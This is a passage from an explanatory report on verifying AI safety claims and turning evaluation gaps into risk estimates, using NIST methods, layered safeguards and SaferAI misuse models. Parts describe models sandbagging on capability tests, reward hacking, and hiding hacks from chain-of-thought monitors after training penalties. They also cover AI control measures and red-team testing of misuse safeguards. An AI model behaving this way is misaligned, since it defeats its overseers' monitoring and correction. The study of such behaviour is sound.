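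Those figures are impressive, but their practical value depends on how common deception is. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive responses and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The company could still use the flags to decide which responses to examine more closely. The absence of a flag is less reassuring, because researchers measured the probe's accuracy on deception they already knew about, which may not be representative of the deception the company needs to detect.

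Seth and Sankarapu give another example, a contest in which several teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with tools for studying the model's internals did better than a team that had neither those tools nor access to the data, so the contest doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

The paper says these methods are too immature to close the audit gap on their own. A model can represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A probe may detect a pattern that accompanies deception in the test examples but does not help cause it. A developer could also train a model to produce favorable probe results.

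One proposal is a voluntary pilot that combines three kinds of evidence. A probe must distinguish the relevant cases accurately. Disabling the parts of the model that the developer identifies must substantially change its behaviour. Comparing the model before and after safety training must show that the internal feature emerged during that training. An independent body would set minimum thresholds in advance, and a verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

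Seth and Sankarapu think that verifiers could run the probes and smaller experiments today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but they describe the full set of tests on models above about 405 billion as aspirational. Their pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can settle using a set of test cases, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. A success would strengthen the evidence for behaviour that testers can already observe, but it would not directly verify that a model has no hidden objective.

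### Limits on capability

A developer can avoid having to determine a model's goals by arguing that the model could not do serious harm whatever those goals were. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outside reviewers have since examined the argument. Capability is easier to test than intent, and intent matters less if a model repeatedly fails at every step of a sabotage plan.

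A capability test measures what a model can do only if the model is trying. A model with a hidden objective might have a reason to underperform, so doubts about its intent also cast doubt on its test results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. However, deliberate underperformance is itself a skill. A model that is poor at recognising tests and planning ahead will find it hard to fail convincingly across hundreds of varied tasks. Low scores therefore become weaker evidence of inability as models improve.

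The company can apply the same idea to what its agent can access. If the agent has no permission to delete the customer database, its intentions towards the database matter much less. The approval gate is a weaker form of this restriction. Researchers call this approach AI control. They design the deployment to limit harm even if the model is working against them. Testers can attack the gate with the most devious commands they can invent, without needing to know whether the agent would ever use them.

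Seth and Sankarapu see control as a complement to evidence from inside the model, because control limits risk only while the safeguards hold. They add that some legal texts concern the model itself. For the company, whose requirement is about destroyed data, good evidence that the controls work may be more useful than an uncertain judgment about the agent's motives.

### When the indicator improves and the gap does not

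Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods. They acknowledge that it misses some misbehaviour, warn that it may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

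Google has since described one way it can fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers.

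Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent
- features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common
- the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent

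A team that monitored only the wording would have reported a large improvement, because the 61 per cent figure counts words, not hacks. If the number of hacks rose in line with the hack-like features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the fall. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models, but it does support Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

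Monitoring AI agents is generally getting harder. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

The company with the coding agent can avoid Google's problem by counting the destructive commands that reach the approval gate, whether or not the agent mentions them in its reasoning. It should still read the reasoning, which may reveal a plan before any command arrives. But if the agent mentions deleting files less often after training, the company should check that the number of destructive commands has also fallen before recording a smaller gap.

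## From a gap to a risk estimate: threat, likelihood and impact

After 3,000 clean trial tasks, the coding agent's verified level is 1 destructive attempt per 1,000 tasks, ten times its limit. A manager deciding whether to release it needs to know how much harm that shortfall could cause. That depends on how many tasks the agent will do, how many attempts the approval gate will stop, and how often an unstopped attempt destroys something that matters.

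An analyst can turn the gap into a risk estimate in six steps:

1. Name the threat that the gap leaves open.
2. Estimate exposure, meaning how often the system will meet that threat.
3. Use the verified level as the vulnerability, the probability that the system fails when it does.
4. Follow the remaining steps from failure to harm, with a probability for each.
5. Estimate the impact.
6. Carry the uncertainty in every figure through to the result.

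### NIST's sequence

These steps are adapted from computer security. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written for US federal agencies, divides an assessment into six tasks. Assessors identify the sources of threat, the events those sources could cause, and the weaknesses those events could exploit. They then estimate the likelihood of harm and its impact, and combine the two into a risk. They can reorder the tasks or return to earlier ones, since finding a new weakness often suggests a new way to exploit it.

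NIST uses "vulnerability" for the weakness itself, such as a missing access check, rather than for a probability of failure.

The guide leaves the arithmetic open. Assessors estimate the likelihood that a threat event starts, then the likelihood that it causes harm once it has started, and combine the two. NIST offers five rules as examples and requires none of them. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting this year and a 1 per cent chance of causing harm if it does:

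| Rule for combining the two | Overall likelihood |
|---|---|
| Take the higher | 10% |
| Take the lower | 1% |
| Count only the chance that the attack starts | 10% |
| Count only the chance that it causes harm | 1% |
| Take an average, here with equal weights | 5.5% |
| Multiply (not among NIST's examples) | 0.1% |

Only multiplication gives the actual chance of a harmful attack. The other rules make more sense for ratings such as "low" and "high", which can't be multiplied, and they give more cautious estimates. Two departments that apply different rules to the same evidence could report likelihoods that differ by a factor of ten, so NIST asks organisations to state which rule they used.

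### Naming the threat

The same event can have different causes. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Similarly, the coding agent might delete a database because it misunderstood a request, followed instructions that an attacker hid in a file, or had a harmful goal of its own.

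The company should estimate these separately. The verified level of 1 in 1,000 applies only to mistakes made during routine work. The trials did not measure how often the agent would obey hidden instructions, because nobody planted any.

Analysts can use a published catalogue to check for threats they have missed. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is one such catalogue, built at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It starts from ATLAS, MITRE's collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, and divides an AI system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the model and the data. For each threat, it lists the relevant safeguards under each element, using NIST's catalogue of security controls. It marks 100 of those controls as potentially affected by AI.

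Each threat also has a note on residual risk. Three of the entries bear on the coding agent:

| Threat | Some suggested safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of data | Access limits, especially on who can change data; a check of backup capacity | Insiders could still do damage, and corruption could go unnoticed |
| Insider threats | Access limits, monitoring | The safeguards make misuse harder to commit and easier to spot, but cannot eliminate it |
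| Backup limitations | Backup policies suited to how the system uses data | Recovery from a backup can always fail |

An analyst who relied on backups would learn from this table to test whether the backups can be restored. But the notes are in words, so the analyst cannot add them up or compare the total with a risk tolerance. The catalogue also concentrates on hostile threats, though Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that accidents can have similar consequences and need attention. If an agent accidentally deletes a file, the same access limits and backups would reduce the harm.

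### Exposure, vulnerability and impact

Exposure has to be measured over a period of time. The company expects to give its agent 200,000 tasks a month. This pre-release forecast could easily be too low, because people tend to give a useful agent more work.

The analyst should calculate vulnerability from the verified level rather than the gap. Suppose testers have verified that the gate stops at least 90 per cent of destructive attempts, against a requirement of 95 per cent. The gap is 5 percentage points, but up to 10 per cent of attempts could get through, so using the gap as the vulnerability would halve the risk estimate. Once the gap closed, the estimate would be zero, even though the gate could still miss 1 attempt in 20.

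A failure may need several further steps before it hurts anyone. NIST recommends writing these out as a threat scenario, partly because some weaknesses matter only after an attacker has exploited others. Each probability in the scenario must be conditional on the step before. In this example, 5 per cent of the destructive attempts that the gate misses cause a serious loss. The rest delete something trivial or something the company can rebuild at little cost. Measuring this percentage across all destructive attempts, including those the gate stopped, would count the gate's benefit twice.

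The impact is $50,000 per serious loss. NIST counts harm to other organisations and individuals as well as to the system's owner, and lets assessors report different kinds of impact separately. If the lost data included patients' medical records, a single figure for the company's repair costs would leave out most of the harm.

### Threat × vulnerability × damage

The calculation has a short general form, which Langford and colleagues credit to Lewis (2006):

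Risk = threat × vulnerability × damage

For this to work as arithmetic, threat has to be a number, such as the expected count of harmful events in a year. In their own version, Langford and colleagues replace damage with "worth":

Risk = threat ∗ (1 − a) ∗ worth

Here *a* is the likelihood that an asset survives an attack, so 1 − *a* is its vulnerability. They describe the asterisk as a convolution, an operation that combines two functions. However, the boundary cases they list are those of ordinary multiplication, where risk is zero exactly when at least one of the three factors is zero.

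These boundary cases show why a large gap can carry no risk. Suppose the company retires its agent but leaves the gate running, and an update then breaks the gate so that it stops nothing. The gap is now as large as it can be, but no destructive commands reach the gate, so there is no threat and no risk. Likewise, files are not vulnerable to accidental deletion by an agent that can only read them, and an agent that works on a disposable copy does no damage by deleting it.

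In practice it is hard to show that a factor is exactly zero. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a year without an attack is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to 3 attacks a year. If a successful attack would cost $10 million, a security team that enters zero for the threat because it has seen no attacks in a year could greatly understate the risk.

### A problem with "worth"

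Langford and colleagues define worth in the printed equation as value × (1 − loss), where loss is what results from a successful attack. This definition is a problem because it makes risk fall as loss rises.

If an attack would destroy a fifth of a database valued at $100,000, the database's worth under this definition is $80,000. If the attack would destroy all of it, its worth is zero, and so is the risk. They cannot have intended this. A few lines later, they describe worth itself as a loss, which might be measured in casualties, time or dollars.

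*Foundations of Value Based Gap Analysis*, a later paper by Langford (2009), suggests what went wrong. It keeps the expression value × (1 − loss), but defines loss as the cost of achieving a given performance. Langford's example is a fast car that isn't worth having because it burns too much petrol. In a 2008 presentation, Langford and colleagues also connect loss with a product's lifetime cost.

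On that reading, worth is an asset's value minus the cost of acquiring it. An attacker can destroy more when an asset is worth more, so risk rises with worth, as it should. The 2007 study seems to have used the wrong kind of loss in the formula. The corrected version still assumes that a successful attack destroys the whole asset. For partial damage, an analyst should multiply the value by the share lost, which gives $20,000 and $100,000 for the two attacks on the database.

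### Layers of protection

Many systems have more than one safeguard between a failure and the harm it could cause. Chemical engineers developed layers of protection analysis in the 1990s to estimate how much a series of safeguards reduces risk. They take one cause and one consequence at a time, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed.

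Suppose the cooling system of a chemical reactor fails once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. An operator who hears the alarm should shut the reactor down, but fails to do so 1 time in 10. A relief valve should then release the pressure, but sticks 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of an explosion is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years, the plant has a tenfold gap. It could close the gap by adding another safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10, or by making the cooling system fail a tenth as often.

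Engineers can express the missing protection as a safety integrity level. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels for safety functions that rarely have to act:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

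The reactor needs a further tenfold reduction, which is at the bottom of level 1. Here the size of the gap determines how good the new safeguard has to be.

The standard judges functions that act often or continuously by their dangerous failures per hour. For these functions, level 1 allows at most one such failure in 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. If an agent made 20 destructive attempts a month, an approval gate that misses 5 per cent of them would miss about one a month, far too many for level 1. The same miss rate could be adequate for a safeguard needed only in rare emergencies.

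Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a tenth of the relief valve's failures come from a cause that also disables the alarm, such as poor maintenance by the same contractor, the frequency of an explosion nearly doubles, to about 0.00019 a year. If the alarm fails every time the valve does, it adds no protection. The frequency then rises to 0.001 a year, and the gap grows from tenfold to a hundredfold, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

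AI safeguards may share causes of failure that are hard to see. Two filters built on the same language model may misunderstand the same command. A person who approves commands after reading the agent's summary of them will probably miss what the agent has misunderstood. The company could look for such overlaps by giving every safeguard the same difficult commands and counting how often they fail together, which it could not learn by multiplying their separate failure rates.

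### The coding agent's expected losses

The company now has all the figures it needs. The calculation below compares the levels it has verified with the levels it required:

| | At the verified levels | If both requirements were met |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Destructive attempts | 200 (1 per 1,000 tasks) | 20 (1 per 10,000 tasks) |
| Attempts the gate misses | 20 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
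| Serious losses | 1 (5%) | 0.05 (5%) |
| Expected cost at $50,000 each | $50,000 a month | $2,500 a month |

The upper estimate is 20 times the estimate for a system that just meets its requirements. The agent's gap accounts for a factor of 10, because its verified failure rate is 10 times the limit. The gate's gap accounts for a factor of 2, because it could miss 10 per cent of attempts instead of 5. The factors multiply because each missed attempt has to pass both stages.

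Even with both gaps closed, the expected loss is up to $2,500 a month, or $30,000 a year. A company willing to accept only $1,000 a month would have to tighten its requirements or find another way to reduce the risk.

The calculation also shows what different remedies would achieve. Better backups that cut the share of missed attempts causing serious losses from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would reduce the upper estimate to $5,000 a month without closing either gap. More evidence could also lower the upper estimate. If the gate's 90 per cent figure came from a test in which it stopped all 30 planted commands, stopping all of another 30 would verify 95 per cent and halve the upper estimate, but the actual risk would not change.

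### Why $50,000 is not a forecast

The upper estimate is the harm if the agent and the gate are both as bad as the evidence allows, though both may be much better.

Laplace's rule of succession gives one possible central estimate by adding one failure and one success to the test results. The agent's estimated failure rate is then 1 in 3,002, and the gate's miss rate, after 30 clean tests, is 1 in 32. The expected cost is about $5,200 a month, roughly a tenth of the upper estimate. However, the rule treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible before testing, which is a strange assumption for a coding agent. The result shows how far a bound can be from a best guess, but using it in a budget would require better evidence.

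The upper estimate isn't a worst case either. Each of the two test bounds has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is only about 90 per cent. The other figures have no stated confidence. Suppose the company's engineers think that between 2 and 10 per cent of missed attempts would cause a serious loss, and that each loss would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. With 20 missed attempts a month, the expected monthly cost could be between $8,000 and $400,000. Most of that range comes from figures that the AI tests didn't measure.

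Actual losses will also vary by chance. If losses occur independently at an average of one a month, about 37 per cent of months will have none and 8 per cent will have three or more. At the required levels, the company would pay nothing in most months and $50,000 about once every 20 months, rather than the average of $2,500 every month. If one bad software update caused the agent to make the same mistake in hundreds of tasks, many losses would occur at once.

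NIST lists other sources of uncertainty that an interval based on past tests won't capture. Assessors may misunderstand the threat, and systems may have undiscovered weaknesses or unnoticed dependencies on each other. NIST suggests reporting ranges instead of single values. For the company, a useful report would give the upper estimate, the range above, and the assumption that changes the result most. Here that assumption is the cost of a serious loss, which the company could investigate without testing the agent again.

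### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip this arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists the reasons risk matrices are popular: they are simple, the colours are easy to understand, they have been around for decades, and people can fill them in with little or no data.

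Risk matrices have serious drawbacks. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the same rating to very different risks, which he calls range compression. Suppose a matrix defines "frequent" as more than once every two years. The coding agent's losses, at $50,000 each, would be rated frequent whether they happened once a month or once every 20 months, so a twentyfold reduction in risk would not change the rating.

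A matrix can even put risks in the wrong order. Consider one with only four cells. It divides likelihood at 50 per cent a year and severity at $500,000, and rates a hazard low if it is below both lines, medium if it is above one of them, and high if it is above both:

| Hazard | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $400,000 | $160,000 | Low |
| B | 45% | $350,000 | $157,500 | Low |
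| C | 10% | $700,000 | $70,000 | Medium |
| D | 70% | $100,000 | $70,000 | Medium |

Both medium hazards have less than half the expected loss of either low one, so ranking them by coin toss would do better on average than using the matrix. Cox showed that matrices can be "worse than useless" in this way when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more damaging hazards are rarer. This pattern is common in safety work, where minor incidents usually outnumber disasters.

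Some of these faults have partial remedies. Britain's National Risk Register ties each likelihood category to a range of probabilities, which makes two assessors less likely to mean different things by "unlikely". But each category covers a fivefold range, so some compression remains. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review of 30 technical papers that presented matrices as best practice. The reviewers concluded that some flaws were correctable but others were more of a problem.

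A risk matrix needs the same subjective judgements as a numerical estimate. Someone who can place a hazard in the "unlikely" row can usually say whether that means 1 per cent or 20 per cent, and a colleague can then challenge the figure. Defenders of matrices can fairly object that a calculation based on guesses is no better than a matrix and looks more precise than it is. NIST similarly says that numerical assessments lose much of their rigour when they conceal subjective judgements. When the evidence is poor, a wide range shows this better than a yellow cell in a matrix does.

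A risk matrix is still reasonable for a first sort, when a team has an afternoon to decide which of a hundred possible hazards to study. It is a poor way to decide whether residual risk is within tolerance or which safeguard to buy. Cox argues that its categories can't be used to allocate resources effectively, because they don't show how much risk each safeguard would remove.

A matrix that rates hazards one at a time also does not account for harm that accumulates. NIST suggests treating repeated harm as a single event with a cumulative impact. This matters for AI agents because they can repeat a small mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

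### Attackers who adapt

So far the calculation has treated threat and vulnerability as separate quantities. That works for a stuck valve or an honest mistake, because neither depends on the safeguards. But attackers can study a safeguard and change their plans, which NIST calls threat shifting. They may wait, choose a less protected target, spend more on the attack, or switch to another method.

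Suppose the gate's 90 per cent success rate is an average over two kinds of destructive command. Ordinary deletions made up 80 per cent of the test commands, and the gate stopped all of them. The other 20 per cent were commands that overwrite a file with blank data, and the gate stopped only half of those. An attacker who discovers this will use only overwriting commands, and the gate's miss rate will rise from 10 to 50 per cent even though the gate is unchanged.

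Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. An analyst who enters the attack as one event with a vulnerability of 10 per cent will understate the risk. An agent deliberately trying to cause damage would pose the same problem, and might know the company's systems better than an outsider.

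Adaptation by attackers can also reduce a company's risk. NIST notes that adversaries are not expected to start an attack they think will fail, so a safeguard may lower the threat as well as the vulnerability. But if the attackers move on to a less protected company, the total harm may not fall, so whether the safeguard has reduced risk depends on whose losses the analyst counts.

Some analysts argue that a probability of deliberate attack is meaningless, because the attack depends on someone's choice and there may be no past attacks to learn from. One response, which is among NIST's five rules, is to assume the attack happens and estimate only what follows. This avoids guessing at motives, and it suits a company that wants to know whether its defences would hold. But it treats every conceivable attack as equally likely, so a company that planned this way for everything would spend as much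 on an attack nobody has a reason to attempt as on one criminals carry out every week.

A sensible compromise is to assume an attack will happen when testing the safeguards, and to use evidence about attackers' abilities and motives when deciding what to fix first. For the coding agent, the company should report the gate's miss rate separately for each method of attack and use the highest rate when estimating the risk from a determined attacker. At a 50 per cent miss rate, ten independent attempts would almost certainly get at least one command past the gate. The company would then have to rely on limiting which files the agent can change and keeping backups that the agent cannot reach.

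## Risk estimates made from AI evaluations

The company could use its test results directly, because a destructive command in a trial is the same kind of event as a destructive command at work. Results from evaluations of general-purpose models rarely match real harms so closely. Testers may find that a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, but someone still has to judge how many more attacks would succeed if criminals had the model.

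Several research groups published methods in 2025 for estimating risk from AI evaluations. All of these methods rely on expert judgement at some point, and that judgement is usually the weakest part of the estimate.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of rare accidents. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how probable each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to general-purpose AI.

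Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that one feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from the system's mistakes and from things it does too well. They then write scenarios that trace each step from the feature to the harm.

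Each scenario gets a severity rating and a likelihood rating. Severity runs from 1, for marginal harm, to 6, for a global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Likelihood runs from 8, for odds between 1:1 and 1:10, down to 0, for odds below one in a trillion. Each likelihood rating applies to one level of severity, so a scenario that could cause either a small or a large loss may need two pairs of ratings.

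The rating also applies to a stated assessment period. If the coding agent and its gate only just met their requirements, the company would expect 0.05 serious losses a month. The chance of at least one such loss would be about 5 per cent in a month, below the top likelihood band, and about 45 per cent in a year, within that band. An assessor using a month would therefore rate the same agent differently from one using a year.

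To estimate the likelihood of a whole scenario, assessors combine the likelihoods of its steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

As in the coding agent's estimate, each probability is conditional on the step before. With probabilities of 50, 10 and 20 per cent, the scenario would have a 1 per cent chance of happening.

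A risk matrix converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. It has the range compression that Cox described, since 54 combinations share ten levels. It is better than most risk matrices because every likelihood band has stated odds and the results include the number of scenarios at each combination.

The summary gives the highest risk level in each part of the assessment instead of an average, so a hundred minor scenarios cannot hide a disastrous one. But a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same overall level as a system with forty such scenarios, so the maximum helps little with the judgement of overall residual risk that the EU's AI Act requires.

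If a team's members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate. This guards against underestimation but biases the result upward. When five estimates scatter evenly around the true value, the highest will usually be too high, and a larger team will tend to overshoot by more.

Assessors can use benchmark scores, attack tests and theoretical arguments as evidence when estimating a likelihood, but they have to decide for themselves how much a given score should change the estimate. The assessment workbook was still an alpha version in its first user tests when the paper appeared.

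### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to turn a benchmark score into the probability that a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed in creating and deploying malware. This is a single step of one scenario, and the probability assumes that the group has already completed the earlier steps.

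The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a group using an AI model would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve. The experts started from a 25 per cent probability of success without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

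The experts worked in two groups. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it within their group and revise it. The averages below, calculated from the revised estimates for the first four puzzles, show how the groups diverged:

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
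| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Members of Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Members of Group B, however, thought that real malware development is messier than solving puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get good results from a model.

For the 244-minute puzzle, the five remaining experts' estimates averaged 48 per cent, but none of them gave a figure close to that. If nothing else in the scenario changed, Group A's estimate would mean about 2.3 times as many successful attacks as without AI, and Group B's about 1.3 times as many. Reporting only the average would hide the most useful result of the exercise, that the risk estimate depends on how well puzzles represent real work.

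After discussion, the gap between the groups' averages for that puzzle grew from 18 to 25 percentage points, mainly because one member of Group A moved from 40 to 55 per cent. People who talk only to their own group may come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

Group A's average falls at the 123-minute puzzle for a different reason. One expert thought this puzzle was tedious rather than creative, and so a worse sign of useful skill than the 42-minute one. Solving time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and its errors carry over into any risk estimate that depends on it.

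Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the probability from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. These figures come from very few people. Eleven experts accepted the invitation, but two could not attend, two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two who misunderstood the question. Some participants also said seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

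### Nine models of cyber misuse

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also from SaferAI, extends the approach to whole scenarios. Experts estimate every quantity in a scenario at five levels of AI capability, with a benchmark task to represent each level. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected damage in a year as:

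attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these factors assuming attackers used little or no AI, drawing on incident statistics, case studies and expert advice. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had full use of a model that could solve a given task. To get the probability of success, they divided the attack into stages and estimated the chance of completing each stage, given success in the one before.

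Every estimate came with a range. To carry this uncertainty through to the result, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. The results show how widely the yearly damage could vary.

Making risk estimates this way takes a lot of expert time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each of them, in two rounds. To estimate the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human expert then checked the model's figures for implausible values.

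The humans and Claude both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of the other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, in places more than ten times as large.

Because the factors are multiplied, two people can consider themselves fairly close on every question and still reach very different estimates of the total risk. If one thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 20 per cent, the total roughly doubles. If the other thinks AI doubles each factor, the total rises sixteenfold.

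The estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. Claude's explanation was that AI tools could hinder or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical reason, that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI.

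An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution with this mean:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that, without AI, an attack most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $21 million, with a mean of $5 million. Claude then estimates that, with AI, the most likely cost rises to $2.5 million, but the range is only $1 million to $5 million. The mean falls to about $2.7 million, so the risk appears to have almost halved. This is because Claude's range leaves out the rare, very expensive attacks.

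The estimates are also less closely tied to the benchmarks in some scenarios than in others. With the models of October 2025, the largest estimated increase was in phishing by amateurs. Neither of the two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a collection of real software flaws), directly tests whether a model can deceive people. The increase is plausible because AI models can write convincing personal emails, but the estimate relies more on Claude's general knowledge than on the test scores.

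These are estimates of risk before safeguards, because the researchers assumed that attackers could use all of the AI model's capabilities. They also left out any improvement in companies' defences. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards, which would bring the result closer to residual risk. For now, they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, though they think the comparisons can help people set priorities.

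Later work includes some of the missing conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same six-step method to propose risk thresholds based on expected harm, and accounts for how a developer releases a model as well as what the model can do.

### From safeguard strength to remaining misuse risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with a measurement of the safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help an inexperienced person cause large-scale harm. The developer relies on refusals, filters and account bans to prevent this.

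The developer first pays a team of testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards. It records how much time each tester spends and how many requests succeed. The testers keep their accounts, because constant bans would interrupt the work, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The result is a curve showing how much effort the safeguards add.

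The developer then has to work out how many people that effort would deter. Clymer and colleagues do this with an uplift model, which calculates annual risk from the number of attempts, the damage from a success, and the chance that an attempt succeeds given how long people are willing to keep trying. The added risk is the annual risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the annual risk with no assistant.

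Suppose that 20 people a year attempt a harmful project, and that anyone who works on it for long enough has a 10 per cent chance of success. With these invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| | Days of work needed | People who would persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 30% | 0.6 |
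| Assistant with safeguards | 160 | 5% | 0.1 |

The assistant would add 0.56 successes a year without safeguards, but adds 0.06 with them. If each success caused $10 million of damage, the remaining added risk would be $600,000 a year, which the developer could compare with its risk tolerance.

The testers measured only the extra 60 days. The share of people who would persist for 160 days comes from a survey of experts, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the true share were 10 per cent instead of 5, the added risk would be $1.6 million a year with the same safeguards.

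The published formula for the risk with no assistant mistakenly uses the success rate for the assistant without safeguards. Taken literally, this would make the added risk zero or negative however weak the safeguards were. The definitions and diagrams make the intended calculation clear.

The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. For example, they assume a fixed number of attempts each year. But if an assistant makes a harmful project look achievable, people who would never otherwise have tried may do so, and in SaferAI's cyber models, AI can increase the number of attackers. A developer would have to choose a number high enough to include these additional people, with little evidence to guide the choice.

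A measurement made before release can also become outdated when users share a new way around the safeguards. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing and commits to fixing any problem within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because harmful projects take people a long time. The method would not suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

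The uplift model is presented as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and is best read that way. Its main achievement is to connect a test of safeguards to a decision about release. Several of the claims that make this connection are supported only by expert assessment, including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the model's inputs are conservative. How much confidence an argument of this kind deserves as a whole is a further question for safety cases.

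### Scoring governance documents

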